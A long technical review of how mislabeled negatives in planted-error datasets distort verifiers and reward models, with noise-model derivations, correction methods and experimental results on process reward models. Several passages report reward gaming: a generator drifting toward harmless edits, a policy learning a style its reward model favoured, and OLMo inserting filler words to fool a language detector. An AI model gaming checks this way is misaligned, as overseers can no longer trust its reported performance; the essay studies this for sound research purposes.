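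If the 20 cases from GPT-5-mini are typical, half of the solutions counted in its 15% false rejection rate contain real errors. At least 7.5% of the solutions with full marks would then contain a critical error. With only 20 cases, this estimate could range from about 4% to 11%, and it excludes any errors that GPT-5-mini also missed.

The formula for measured detection has a counterpart here. If a share *m* of the examples labelled correct are actually wrong, then

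measured false rejection = (1 − *m*)*f* + *mr*

where *f* is now the false rejection rate on work that is really correct. Suppose that *m* is 10%. A strong verifier that detects 90% of these hidden errors and rejects 2% of correct work would have a measured false rejection rate of 10.8%. A weak one that detects 40% and rejects 5% would have a rate of 8.5%. The strong verifier would seem to raise more false alarms because it finds more of the errors that the annotators missed.

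The audit has weaknesses. Huang and colleagues judged the cases themselves, and their method looks better if the objections are sound, though they have published the cases so that others can check them. The nine minor errors reported by GPT-5 may also count as errors under a strict grading standard but not under a lenient one.

Because of the problems with human labels, Huang and colleagues used GPT-5 to label a third benchmark, QiuZhen-Bench, and tested weaker models on it. GPT-5 may catch errors that people miss, but two of its 20 objections in the audit were unfounded, so its labels can also include false errors.

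In a benchmark with planted errors, the "correct" original may already contain a mistake. If someone plants a second error in it, both versions are wrong. A verifier that rejects both is right both times, but the benchmark counts one success and one false alarm.

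## What mislabeled negatives teach a verifier in theory

Mislabeled examples in a test set distort a verifier's score, but correcting the labels and recalculating the score fixes this. In a training set, they change which work the verifier learns to accept. The damage depends on how many there are, and even more on whether they resemble work labeled correct.

### The noise model

Let *x* be a piece of work, or one step of it, as the verifier sees it. Two probabilities describe what happens to it:

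- *h*(*x*) is the probability that *x* is correct. It can lie between 0 and 1 because the verifier may not see everything that matters, such as the rest of a program.
- *p*(*x*) is the probability that *x* carries the label "wrong" if it is correct.

Suppose that all the originals really are correct, so that wrong work never carries the label "correct". An example then has the label "correct" only if it is correct and has escaped mislabeling:

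P(label is "correct") = (1 − *p*(*x*)) *h*(*x*)

Verifiers usually train on a loss whose average is lowest when the score equals the probability that the label is "correct". With enough data and a flexible enough model, the score therefore approaches (1 − *p*(*x*))*h*(*x*) rather than *h*(*x*). *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves a more general version that also allows wrong work to be labeled "correct". If this happens with probability *q*(*x*), the formula gains the term *q*(*x*)(1 − *h*(*x*)).

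### Equal noise mostly moves the threshold

If all correct work has the same chance *p* = 0.2 of being labeled wrong, every score is 80% of what it should be. Work that is certainly correct scores 0.8, and work with an even chance of being correct scores 0.4. The order stays the same, so best-of-N picks the same solution. Weighted majority voting also picks the same answer, because every total shrinks by the same factor.

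The noise matters if the verifier accepts everything that scores above 0.5. Work then needs an *h* above 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 to be accepted, so the verifier rejects some work that is more likely right than wrong. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 fixes this.

Equal noise can also change the ranking if the system multiplies step scores. Suppose *p* is 0.05, so a step that is certainly correct scores 0.95. If every step is certainly correct, a five-step solution scores 0.95⁵ = 0.77 and a ten-step solution scores 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60. Even if one step of the shorter solution has only an 80% chance of being correct, that solution scores 0.62 and ranks higher. Using the lowest step score instead of the product avoids this penalty on length.

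### Uneven noise can reverse the ranking

Now suppose that *p* differs between two pieces of work:

| Work | *h* | *p* | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual, but very likely correct | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Familiar, but doubtful | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.57 |

The verifier prefers the doubtful work. No threshold can fix this, because any threshold low enough to accept the first also accepts the second.

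Menon and colleagues show that noise can change the ranking, and they give conditions under which it doesn't. With one-sided noise, the ranking is preserved if *p* never rises as *h* rises, meaning that more clearly correct work is mislabeled no more often than less clearly correct work. This is plausible for human annotators, who make most of their mistakes on hard cases. Harmless edits don't fit this pattern, because a step changed from "3 and 7" to "7 and 3" is as clearly correct as before, but the developer labels it "wrong" every time.

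Wrong work can outrank correct work only if the verifier is also uncertain. If it could always tell whether work was correct, *h* would be 1 for all correct work and 0 for all wrong work. Correct work would score 1 − *p* and wrong work would score 0, so the ranking would hold unless *p* reached 1. Uneven noise is therefore most dangerous on hard problems, where a verifier has less other evidence to use.

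### From the contamination rate to *p*

The contamination rate is a share of the examples labelled "wrong", while *p* is a share of the correct work. If the contamination rate is *e* and the developer makes *k* planted errors from each original, then

average *p* = *ke* / (1 + *ke*)

If a dataset has 1,000 originals and 1,000 planted errors, and 100 of the planted errors are still correct, then 100 of its 1,100 correct examples are labeled "wrong" and the average *p* is about 9%. With five planted errors per original and the same contamination rate, 500 of 1,500 correct examples are mislabeled, or 33%. A developer can raise the average *p* just by making more edited copies of each original.

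The average can hide a much worse problem. Suppose that all 1,000 originals share one familiar style. Of the 100 harmless edits, 60 keep that style and 40 produce something unusual, such as `x.find(y) <= -1`:

| Style | Correct, labelled "correct" | Correct, labelled "wrong" | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1,000 | 60 | 5.7% |
| Unusual | 0 | 40 | 100% |
| Both | 1,000 | 100 | 9.1% |

The learned score for unusual work approaches 0 however good the work is. As Menon and colleagues point out, labels this noisy carry no information about whether an example is correct, because the label is the same either way. More data of the same kind would not help.

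Unusual originals would lower *p*. In a given style, *p* falls below one half only when there are more originals than harmless edits. In this example, 41 unusual originals would be just enough, and 160 would bring *p* down to 20%.

### How "different" can come to mean "wrong"

A verifier trained on such data may learn to detect edits instead of errors. The argument for this has five premises:

1. The originals share features that have nothing to do with correctness, such as one model's way of phrasing a step.
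2. Editing disturbs those features, whether or not it introduces an error.
3. Some edits are harmless but stay in the data with the label "wrong".
4. The data contain little or no work that lacks the shared features and is labelled "correct".
5. The verifier can detect the missing features at least as easily as it can detect errors.

If all five hold, the verifier fits its training data best when it scores work by its resemblance to the originals. In the example with 1,000 originals and 1,000 planted errors, a perfect judge of correctness would match only 95% of the labels, because it would disagree with the 100 mistaken ones, while a verifier that recognised every edit would match 100%.

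The edit detector has this advantage because of the third premise. If no edit were harmless, both verifiers would match every label and fit the data equally well. Removing all the mislabeled examples therefore removes the edit detector's advantage, but a verifier could still learn to detect edits if that were easier than detecting errors.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes the same weakness in reward models, which often give high scores for length or formatting because these features were correlated with good answers in the training data. The usual training objective does not require a model to separate such features from answer quality.

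How well the premises hold depends on how the developer makes the data. Chi and Wang generate correct chains of logic from a pool of rule templates, so the first premise clearly applies. But each corrupted chain keeps the starting conditions and rule applications of its original, which leaves fewer superficial differences for a verifier to exploit. They also check that a corrupted step does not follow from earlier steps, which removes most harmless edits.

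Srivastava and colleagues' method weakens the fourth premise. They have a language model make good answers worse and poor answers better, and they label the improved answers as better than the originals. A reward model trained on both kinds of pair can't do well by penalising every rewritten answer. They also attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and label each pair a tie, since neither answer addresses the question. This teaches the reward model to ignore the other differences between the answers.

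### When the noise would not matter

A low average *p* is reassuring only if *p* is low in every style the verifier will judge, or if the exceptions are rare in use. With a strong generator, under 2% of the planted errors may be harmless, and with one planted error per original, the average *p* is then under 2% as well. But the 40 unusual examples in the table are less than 4% of the correct work in the training data. If the verifier later judges a new model that usually writes in that style, such work could be most of what it sees.

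Large models trained on large datasets can average out random mistakes, but more data only brings the score closer to (1 − *p*(*x*))*h*(*x*). To learn *h*(*x*), the model needs information from another source. For example, it may already know from earlier training that `find` never returns anything below −1. Training would then have to stop before the model learned to reproduce the labels that contradict this.

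Even random noise has a cost. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, analyse a simplified process reward model in which every label flips with the same probability, *η*. They acknowledge that real noise differs from step to step. Once the model has reached its ideal parameters, the average squared size of the update from one step is proportional to

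(1 − 4*η*) *h*(1 − *h*) + *η*

When a verifier correctly gives a step a 99% chance of being correct, the expected squared difference between the label and its prediction is 0.0099 without label noise and 0.058 if 5% of labels flip. Label noise then dominates the updates. As a verifier improves, more of its remaining training signal comes from mistaken labels.

Varied originals keep a verifier from learning to reject a correct style only if the originals in that style outnumber the harmless edits in it. They probably do for "7 and 3", because many people and models would write the numbers in that order. They probably don't for `x.find(y) <= -1`, but hardly anyone writes that, so a verifier that rejects it does little damage. The styles to worry about are rare among the originals but common in the work the verifier will judge.

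### Selecting the errors that the verifier misses

Developers who want subtle errors may keep only those that the current verifier misses. Like keeping only surviving mutants, this removes most of the real errors and leaves most of the harmless edits. Let *e* again be the contamination rate, and suppose the verifier rejects a share *r* of real errors and a share *f* of harmless edits. Among the planted errors it accepts,

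harmless share = *e*(1 − *f*) / [*e*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *r*)]

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 planted errors are harmless and the verifier rejects 10% of those. It accepts the other 45. The harmless share then depends on how many of the 950 real errors it catches:

| Real errors detected | Real errors missed | Harmless edits accepted | Harmless share of the misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 190 | 45 | 19% |
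| 95% | 47.5 | 45 | 49% |
| 99% | 9.5 | 45 | 83% |

Selection contaminates the data more as the verifier improves. At 95% detection, it raises the contamination rate from 5% to about 49%. If the developer collects as many of these misses as there are originals, the average *p* rises from just under 5% to about 33%.

Requiring only one miss in several attempts, as OpenAI did for CriticGPT, is less extreme. With three attempts and the same rates, the harmless share would be 27% if the attempts were independent and 49% if all three always had the same result.

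Srivastava and colleagues also select by difficulty, keeping new pairs that an earlier reward model gets wrong or is unsure about. They verify the pairs too, but if a "worse" answer that is really just as good passes verification, its pair is likely to be selected, because a good reward model would be unsure which answer to prefer.

Repeating the selection can make the data look cleaner because the verifier has learned to reject more correct work. Suppose that training on the selected examples teaches the verifier to reject half of all harmless edits instead of a tenth, while it still catches 95% of real errors. It now accepts 25 harmless edits per 1,000 planted errors, and their share of the misses falls from 49% to 34%.

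### What a generator learns from the same reward

Some systems train a generator to fool the verifier, which gives the generator an incentive to produce the harmless edits that this selection favors. Suppose the generator earns one point whenever the verifier accepts its altered work. At the rates above, it earns a point for 5% of typical real errors and 90% of harmless edits, so a harmless edit earns 18 times as many points on average. The generator will therefore drift towards harmless edits unless it finds real errors that the verifier accepts even more often.

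Juneja and colleagues counter this by deducting a point when their rule-based checker finds that the new step is still correct. Let *m* be the probability that the checker misclassifies a harmless edit as a real error. A harmless edit earns a point with probability 0.9*m* and loses one with probability 1 − *m*, for an average of 1.9*m* − 1. A real error earns 0.05 on average if the checker always detects it. Harmless edits therefore earn more on average only if the checker misclassifies them more than 55% of the time.

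If harmless edits scored zero instead of losing a point, they would have the higher expected reward as soon as *m* exceeded 5.6%. The penalty therefore provides a wide safety margin, but *m* may differ between kinds of edit. A checker that is right 95% of the time overall may still be wrong most of the time about one kind of edit, and the generator is rewarded for producing that kind.

### Training on pairs

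Many reward models train on pairs of answers instead of single labels. The standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, converts two scores into a probability that the first answer is better:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*s*ᴀ − *s*ʙ)))

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded winner more probable. In a pair made by planting an error, the recorded winner is always the original. If the edit was harmless, the two answers should get the same score, but the training loss keeps falling as the original's score rises above the edited answer's. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 at a gap of 2 and 0.02 at a gap of 4. No finite gap minimises the loss on that pair, so only other pairs or limits on the training can stop the gap from growing.

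The other pairs must include some that favour the unusual version. If a share *w* of the pairs with the same visible difference favour it, the best gap is log((1 − *w*)/*w*), which is 2.2 if *w* is 10% and 0 if *w* is 50%.

A verifier's preference for one of two correct answers is harmful only when it carries over to other comparisons. An unusual correct answer then starts 2.2 points behind a familiar wrong one.

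Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, study what happens when people have to pick a winner between answers they consider equally good. If people choose at random in such cases, as the paper assumes, the learned reward gap between two equally good answers is still 0, but real gaps come out too small. The amount of shrinkage depends on *θ*, which measures how readily people call a tie. If *θ* is 5, a true gap of 1 comes out as about 0.58. Planted-error pairs violate the assumption of random choice because the original wins every tie, which creates a consistent bias towards the original.

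A model with a third outcome, "tie", avoids the forced choice. In the version Liu and colleagues use, two answers with equal scores have a two in three chance of a tie if *θ* is 5. *Reward Lightning* (2026), which trains reward models for video generation, reports that standard training often left sizeable score gaps within tied pairs, and that adding the third outcome brought them close to zero.

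Simpler ways of handling ties may also work. *RENEW* (2026) trains models that predict how an environment will change, using comparisons between pairs of predictions. It compared dropping tied pairs with training the model to give each side an even chance, and found small and inconsistent differences. But all these methods require knowing which pairs are tied, so they can't be applied when a harmless edit creates a tie that nobody detects.

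*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) addresses preference data in which an unknown subset of the labels is wrong. DPO, or direct preference optimization, trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The paper changes the loss so that the effects of randomly reversed preferences cancel out on average. Harmless edits don't cause random reversals, because the original is always labeled as the preferred response.

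### Correcting the loss

In 2013, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed how to train on mislabeled examples as though the labels were right, on average, if the error rates are known. Let *L*₊ be the loss that an example would have with the label "correct", and *L*₋ its loss with the label "wrong". For one-sided noise at a constant rate *p*, their correction becomes:

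- for an example labelled "wrong", use *L*₋ as usual
- for an example labelled "correct", use (*L*₊ − *pL*₋) / (1 − *p*)

If *p* is 0.2 and there are 100 similar pieces of correct work, 80 are labelled "correct" and 20 "wrong". The correction counts each of the 80 as 1.25 correct examples and −0.25 wrong ones. Together they count as 100 correct examples and −20 wrong ones, and the −20 cancels the 20 mistaken labels.

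Natarajan and colleagues also give a simpler method that weights the two kinds of mistake differently. If *p* is 0.2, rejecting an example labelled "correct" gets a weight of 0.6 and accepting one labelled "wrong" gets a weight of 0.4. This has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4.

Both methods assume that the error rate is the same for all correct work. If it varies and the developer uses the average, *p̄*, the corrected verifier learns

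(1 − *p*(*x*)) *h*(*x*) / (1 − *p̄*)

Using an average of 9.1% raises both scores by 10%, from 0.45 to 0.495 and from 0.57 to 0.627, so the doubtful work still ranks first. Correct work that appears only among the negatives still scores 0.

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, apply the same idea to language models that learn from an imperfect verifier's rewards. They correct the rewards, not the labels that trained the verifier. To estimate the verifier's error rates, they take correct answers, corrupt half of them by changing numbers or adding bugs, and count the verifier's mistakes. They use one pair of rates for all questions and leave rates that vary by question for future work.

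Their estimates also depend on planted errors. For the reward model AceMath-7B-RM, they found a false acceptance rate of 2.0% and a false rejection rate of 39.2%. If 2% of the corrupted answers were still correct, and the model accepted these answers as often as other correct ones (60.8% of the time), these answers would account for 1.2 of the 2.0 percentage points in the measured false acceptance rate.

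The error rates may also change during training. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, argue that estimating these rates requires true labels, and that false acceptances become more common as a model learns to satisfy incomplete checks. A similar problem arises when a developer keeps selecting the errors that the latest verifier misses, because the share of those errors that are harmless changes with every round.

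### Treating "wrong" as "unlabelled"

A developer can also use positive-unlabeled learning, which trains a model on examples known to be positive and examples that could be either positive or negative. The developer treats the originals as known positives and the planted errors as unlabeled instead of wrong.

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, applied this method to 2,453 records from a specialised protein database and 4,906 from a general one. Nobody had yet decided whether the general records belonged in the specialised database, and a manual check found that 348 of them (7%) did.

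The method starts by training an ordinary classifier to predict which examples have the positive label. Call its score *g*(*x*), and let *c* be the share of all positive examples that have the label, which is 1 − *p* in the notation used here. If *c* is the same for every positive example, then

*h*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) / *c*

The developer estimates *c* by averaging the classifier's scores over labelled positives held out from training. In a simulation by Elkan and Noto, the true value was 0.2, and 20 labelled examples gave an estimate of 0.193.

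They also describe a way to retrain the classifier. Each unlabelled example enters the new training data twice, once as a positive with weight *v* and once as a negative with weight 1 − *v*, where

*v* = ((1 − *c*) / *c*) × (*g*(*x*) / (1 − *g*(*x*)))

With 1,000 originals and 100 harmless edits, (1 − *c*)/*c* is 0.1. A planted "error" that scores 0.9 gets a *v* of 0.9, so it is treated as very likely correct in retraining. One that scores 0.05 gets a *v* of about 0.005. The method therefore recognizes harmless edits that look like originals but still treats unusual ones as wrong.

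Elkan and Noto assume that the labelled positives are a random sample of all positives. Planted-error data violate this assumption, because the correct examples without the label are the ones that someone edited. In the two-style example, a verifier that judged familiar work perfectly would score correct familiar work at 1,000/1,060, or 0.943. The estimate of *p* would then be 5.7% instead of 9.1%, because the 40 unusual examples would not affect it. If the verifier could recognise every edit, all the originals would score 1, and the method would estimate that no examples were mislabeled.

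Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, let the chance of being labelled, *p*(*x*), differ between examples. If a developer knows this chance for every example and it is never zero, the corrected loss above gives the right weights once each example's *p*(*x*) replaces the constant. If the chance is unknown and can take any value, the data can't show whether an example is unlabelled because it is probably wrong or because correct examples like it are rarely labelled.

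Bekker and colleagues get around this by assuming that the chance depends on only a few known features. A developer could apply this by sorting the data into kinds of work, such as loop conditions or comparisons with a library function's result, and checking a sample of the planted errors in each kind to get a separate *p*. This would not help with a kind that has no originals, because *p* is then 1 and there are no labelled examples to weight more heavily. It also fails if the labels depend on something the data do not record. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) notes that modelling such data is impossible until the missing information becomes available.

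Xu, He and colleagues deal with the reverse problem, in which only the label "wrong" is reliable. In their code experiments, every program that failed the public tests was wrong, but so were 20% to 67% of the programs that passed, depending on the model and the benchmark. They therefore train the language model only to avoid the failures, and never reward it for a program that passes.

A verifier trained only on the original solutions, without the planted errors, could fit the data perfectly by accepting everything. Its training data must include some negatives that a reliable test or proof checker has confirmed are wrong, and enough correct work in the same styles that it doesn't learn to treat an unusual form as an error.

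## What experiments show about training on wrong negatives

In theory, harmless edits labelled "wrong" teach a verifier to reject correct work that looks unusual. A direct test would be to train several verifiers on planted errors and vary only the share of edits that leave the work correct. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

The closest evidence comes from verifiers trained on other kinds of noisy labels and from language models trained with rewards from faulty verifiers. Most of these studies mix correct work labelled wrong, which is what a harmless edit produces, with wrong work labelled correct. Results about wrong work labelled correct provide little evidence about the effect of harmless edits.

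### The same solutions with different labels

Zhang and colleagues, at Alibaba's Qwen team, came closest to the missing experiment. They labelled the same 860,000 solutions in two ways and trained a process reward model on each set of labels. The first set came from sampled continuations, eight per step. For the second, the language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct read each step and judged it. The two verifiers then behaved very differently on ProcessBench:

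| Problems | Continuation labels: first mistake found | Continuation labels: flawless solutions accepted | Judge's labels: first mistake found | Judge's labels: flawless solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 62.3% | 91.2% | 44.0% | 99.0% |
| MATH (competitions) | 35.2% | 71.9% | 33.5% | 94.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 12.7% | 41.3% | 24.7% | 97.1% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | 12.1% | 54.4% | 22.3% | 95.4% |

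On OlympiadBench, the verifier trained on continuation labels rejected 59% of the flawless solutions, and the other verifier rejected 3%. A verifier rejects a solution if it rejects any step, so a modest error rate per step is enough to produce a high rejection rate. If steps were independent, a verifier with a 10.5% chance of rejecting each correct step would reject 59% of flawless eight-step solutions.

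Mislabeled negatives would be expected to have this effect, because continuation labels mark more correct steps wrong on hard problems, where the false rejections were also much more common. But continuation labels also mark some wrong steps correct, and the judge makes mistakes too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mislabeled negatives.

Noisy continuation labels don't always produce a verifier that rejects too much. In the same study, the verifier trained on Math-Shepherd, a public dataset of about 440,000 solutions that also has continuation labels, accepted 93.8% of the flawless OlympiadBench solutions but found the first mistake in only 7.4% of the flawed ones.

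Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions for which the two labelling methods placed the first mistake in the same place. This left about 40% of them, or roughly 344,000. A verifier trained on these located mistakes far better than one trained on all 860,000 continuation labels, and about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. The filter removes disputed positive labels as well as disputed negative ones, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from removing mislabeled negatives.

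The over-rejection is easy to overlook when verifiers are tested on picking the best of eight solutions to the same problem. On this test, continuation labels gave an average accuracy of 65.9%, the judge's labels 65.3%, and human labels 64.9%, the reverse of their order on ProcessBench. Zhang and colleagues point out that some solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, and that a verifier gets credit for passing them. Another possible reason, based on the noise model, is that if false rejections depend mostly on how hard the problem is, they lower all eight scores together and leave the ranking much the same.

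### Mislabeled steps cluster on hard problems

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured where continuation labels go wrong by having four models label the 3,400 solutions in ProcessBench, which already have human labels. Each model also answered every question 16 times from scratch, and its share of right answers was its "self-confidence" on that question.

Labels that put the first mistake too early, so that a correct step counted as wrong, were concentrated on questions the labelling model could seldom solve. For the stronger of the two models examined most closely, labels that put the mistake too late were concentrated on questions that model usually solved, because it often noticed the mistake and recovered.

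The chance that all eight continuations fail after a correct step drops as the model gets better at the problem, from 43% if each has a 10% chance of success to 0.4% if each has a 50% chance. Excluding questions that the labelling model rarely solves should therefore remove most of the mislabeled negatives, but it also removes the hard problems, from which a verifier has the most to learn.

*SCAN* does leave those questions out. It takes right answers to questions that the model usually solves as correct throughout, and labels individual steps only in solutions with wrong answers. It then adjusts the labels in two ways:

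- A step that comes shortly before the first apparent mistake (within two steps) gets a partial label instead of a full "correct", because the real mistake may be earlier than it seems.
- That partial label is the share of successful continuations divided by the model's self-confidence, up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose a model solves a question half the time. If four of eight continuations from a step succeed, the step's label is 0.5 / 0.5 = 1. If only one succeeds, the label is 0.125 / 0.5 = 0.25. Dividing by the model's success rate on the question compensates for a weak labelling model, but a correct step still gets a label of 0 if every continuation from it fails, and only the choice of questions can prevent this.

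Ding and colleagues' method for correcting labels raised the ProcessBench score from 19.9 to 59.1. It fixed both correct steps labeled as wrong and wrong steps labeled as correct, so the gain can't be attributed to removing wrong negatives alone.

### Relabelling by the verifier's own confidence

In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) dealt with the two kinds of mistake in separate stages, which makes their results more informative. They started from 128,000 solutions, whose steps, about a million in total, were labelled by continuation.

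The first stage was meant to catch wrong steps labelled correct. A language model read each step's successful continuations and looked for any that went back and corrected the step. Those no longer counted as evidence that the step was correct.

The second stage was mainly for correct steps labelled wrong. Xie and colleagues trained a verifier, had it score every step in its own training data, and replaced a label with the score wherever the two differed by more than a set amount. Then they trained again on the new labels, and repeated the process several times. These are the averages over the four parts of ProcessBench:

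| Training labels | First mistake found | Flawless solutions accepted | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original continuation labels | 20% | 71% | 30.4 |
| After the first stage | 35% | 72% | 44.3 |
| After both stages | 47% | 74% | 57.4 |

(The paper's other figures imply a combined score of about 47 after the first stage, not 44.3.)

After the second stage, the verifier's acceptance of flawless solutions rose by about two points on average, and on OlympiadBench it fell from 61.2% to 60.5%. Nearly all of the improvement came from finding more mistakes. Acceptance should have risen sharply if mislabeled negatives had been making the verifier reject correct work and the second stage had removed them. Either the second stage left most of the mislabeled negatives in place, or the over-rejection had another cause.

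The first possibility is quite likely, because the method can correct a label only when the verifier's score contradicts it. If the verifier has already learned to reject some kind of correct step, its low score matches the mistaken label, and the label stays. This applies to harmless edits in a style that never appears among the positive examples.

Xie and colleagues argue that strong disagreement usually points to a bad label, because few bad labels remain after the first stage. Their comparison with human labels on part of PRM800K, the dataset of step labels from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, gives less reason for confidence. For the model that labelled their training data, the first stage raised accuracy only from 66.5% to 69.3%, so about three labels in ten still disagreed with the annotators.

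The multimodal study by Li, Huang and colleagues can't settle the matter either, because its analysis treats the two kinds of mistake alike.

### A reward model that rejected two in five correct answers

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty verifiers. It includes El Mansouri and colleagues' estimate that AceMath-7B-RM, NVIDIA's reward model for mathematics, has a false acceptance rate of 2.0% and a false rejection rate of 39.2% on GSM8K. The false rejection rate looks like the damage that the theory predicts.

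*AceMath* (2024) reports that 14 language models each wrote four answers to some 350,000 problems, and a program compared the final answers with GPT-4o-mini's. The negatives were therefore not planted errors, so harmless edits can't have caused AceMath's result. But such programs sometimes reject a right answer in an unexpected form, such as 0.5 instead of 1/2, so the data still contained mislabeled negatives.

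NVIDIA tried to remove mislabeled negatives by scoring all the answers with a stronger reward model and drawing negatives from the lowest-scoring answers labeled wrong. This raised accuracy at choosing among eight answers from 67.07% to 67.41%. The filter also removed the most convincing real errors, and losing them may have cancelled some of the benefit, so the small gain doesn't prove that mislabeled negatives were harmless.

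The 39.2% could also result from the threshold El Mansouri and colleagues used, which counted any score above zero as acceptance. AceMath's training loss depends only on the differences between scores for the same problem, so adding 3 to every score would leave the loss unchanged but raise many more answers above zero. Zero therefore has no fixed meaning for this model, and a threshold that is too high would produce this combination of very few false acceptances and many false rejections. The model still ranked answers well. Given eight answers to a GSM8K problem, it picked a correct one 96.7% of the time, compared with 98.9% for a perfect verifier.

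Style may also have contributed. The reward model had trained on answers written by language models, but the correct answers in the test may have been GSM8K's own solutions, which people wrote. *AceMath* notes that human solutions tend to be shorter and less detailed. The reward model could therefore have come to treat a different style as wrong without any planted errors.

The figure is also less precise than it looks. El Mansouri and colleagues report a sample of 747 correct and 747 corrupted answers, but their rates for another mathematics model, 21.57% and 32.35%, don't correspond to a whole number of answers out of 747. All four rates would fit samples of 102. In that case, the underlying rate of false rejections could be anywhere from about 30% to 49%.

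A high false rejection rate alone is weak evidence of contaminated training data, because GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model, also rejected more than half of the correct modules in RTLReviewBench.

### Do scores survive rewording?

A more specific test is to reword correct solutions without changing their meaning. If a verifier has learned to reject whatever looks different from the originals, it should give the reworded versions lower scores.

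In an experiment cited by Gupta and Joshi, researchers trained a language model on rewards from a process reward model. When they rephrased the language model's solutions, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared, so a good part of what it had learned was a style of writing that the reward model scored highly. The experiment doesn't show how the reward model came to score that style highly.

RewardBench, a benchmark reported in *AceMath*, pairs a correct solution written by a person with a wrong one written by GPT-4. A verifier can do well on it by recognising human writing, whether or not it understands the mathematics. RewardMath, also reported there, removes this clue by using a correct solution that GPT-4 has rewritten, and compares it with nine wrong ones.

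ArmoRM, a general-purpose reward model, chose the correct solution 98.7% of the time on RewardBench and 20.5% of the time on RewardMath. RewardMath sets the correct solution against nine wrong ones instead of one, but this explains little of the drop. A model that won each comparison 98.7% of the time would beat all nine about 89% of the time if the comparisons were independent, and more often if its mistakes were concentrated on certain problems. AceMath-7B-RM fell from 92.6% to 57.8%, slightly better than the 50% that the same calculation gives. It was trained on answers from many different models, which may have taught it to pay less attention to who wrote a solution. The two benchmarks also use different wrong answers, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to the rewriting.

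Rule-based answer checkers, which aren't trained, can also be sensitive to the form of an answer. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four common configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference.

### Random false rejections mostly slow learning

Over-rejection matters most when a verifier supplies the rewards for training a language model. In the usual method, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and training favors those that score above the group's average.

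Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and deliberately corrupted the test results. In the main experiment, each time a problem came up, they made a new random draw, with a fixed probability of reversing the results for the whole group of answers. At rates up to 20%, the average score on 90 other problems stayed within one point of the 0.890 that the model reached with accurate rewards. At the 20% rate, the 95% interval is wider, from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

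Reversing a whole group is a mild form of noise. At a rate of 20%, four in five updates move the model in the right direction and one moves it in the opposite direction, so on average 60% of the signal remains. Reversing single answers also scrambles the order within a group, and it seems to lower the final score more. At a rate of 10%, the final score was 0.863 with single answers reversed and 0.883 with whole groups reversed, though the first figure comes from only two training runs.

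These experiments don't isolate the effect of false rejections. Plesner and colleagues also tried unequal error rates, but they made one random decision about whether to flip the grades of all the correct answers in a group, and another for all the wrong ones. Every answer fails if only the correct answers' grades are flipped, and every answer passes if only the wrong answers' grades are. Either way, all the answers get the same grade and the model learns nothing from the group, so the design can't distinguish the effects of false rejections from those of false acceptances.

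*Rate or Fate?* (2026), another study of code generation, compares false rejections with false acceptances. According to Gupta and Joshi, a model with accurate rewards scored 20.8. When the two random error rates added up to 70%, the model scored 16.0 if most of the errors were false rejections and 14.6 if most were false acceptances. False rejections did a little less damage, but they still lowered the score by 4.8 points.

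### Systematic false rejections change what the model writes

A verifier trained on harmless edits wouldn't reject correct work at random. It would reject the same kinds of correct work every time. To see the difference, suppose a model writes four answers. Two are correct and in its usual form, one is correct but in another form, and one is wrong. One verifier rejects half of all correct answers at random. Another always rejects the usual form and never the other:

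| Answer | Random: average reward | Random: above or below group average | Systematic: reward | Systematic: above or below group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, usual form (two answers) | 0.5 | +0.125 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Correct, other form | 0.5 | +0.125 | 1 | +0.75 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.375 | 0 | −0.25 |

With random rejection, every correct answer still scores higher on average than the wrong one, so training still favors correct answers, but less strongly. With systematic rejection, two correct answers are penalized as much as the wrong one, and the model learns to switch to the form that is still accepted.

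In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to add and subtract decimals, and altered an otherwise perfect verifier so that it made chosen mistakes. When the verifier rejected correct answers that contained a common formatting mark, the models stopped using the mark and ended up with nearly the same accuracy as with accurate rewards, though they took longer to reach it.

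In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, which at first meant almost all correct answers. This only delayed the two models' improvement at arithmetic. A model from Alibaba's Qwen family learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that made the language detector misidentify the language.

This works only if the model can find a correct answer that the verifier accepts. Egashira and colleagues point out that if a verifier rejects every answer in some field, training in that field can at best level off, because no answer gets a reward. Similarly, if the verifier rejects an unfamiliar method of proof and a problem has no familiar solution, the model's correct attempts get no reward. A test that measures only accuracy would also not show a loss of variety.

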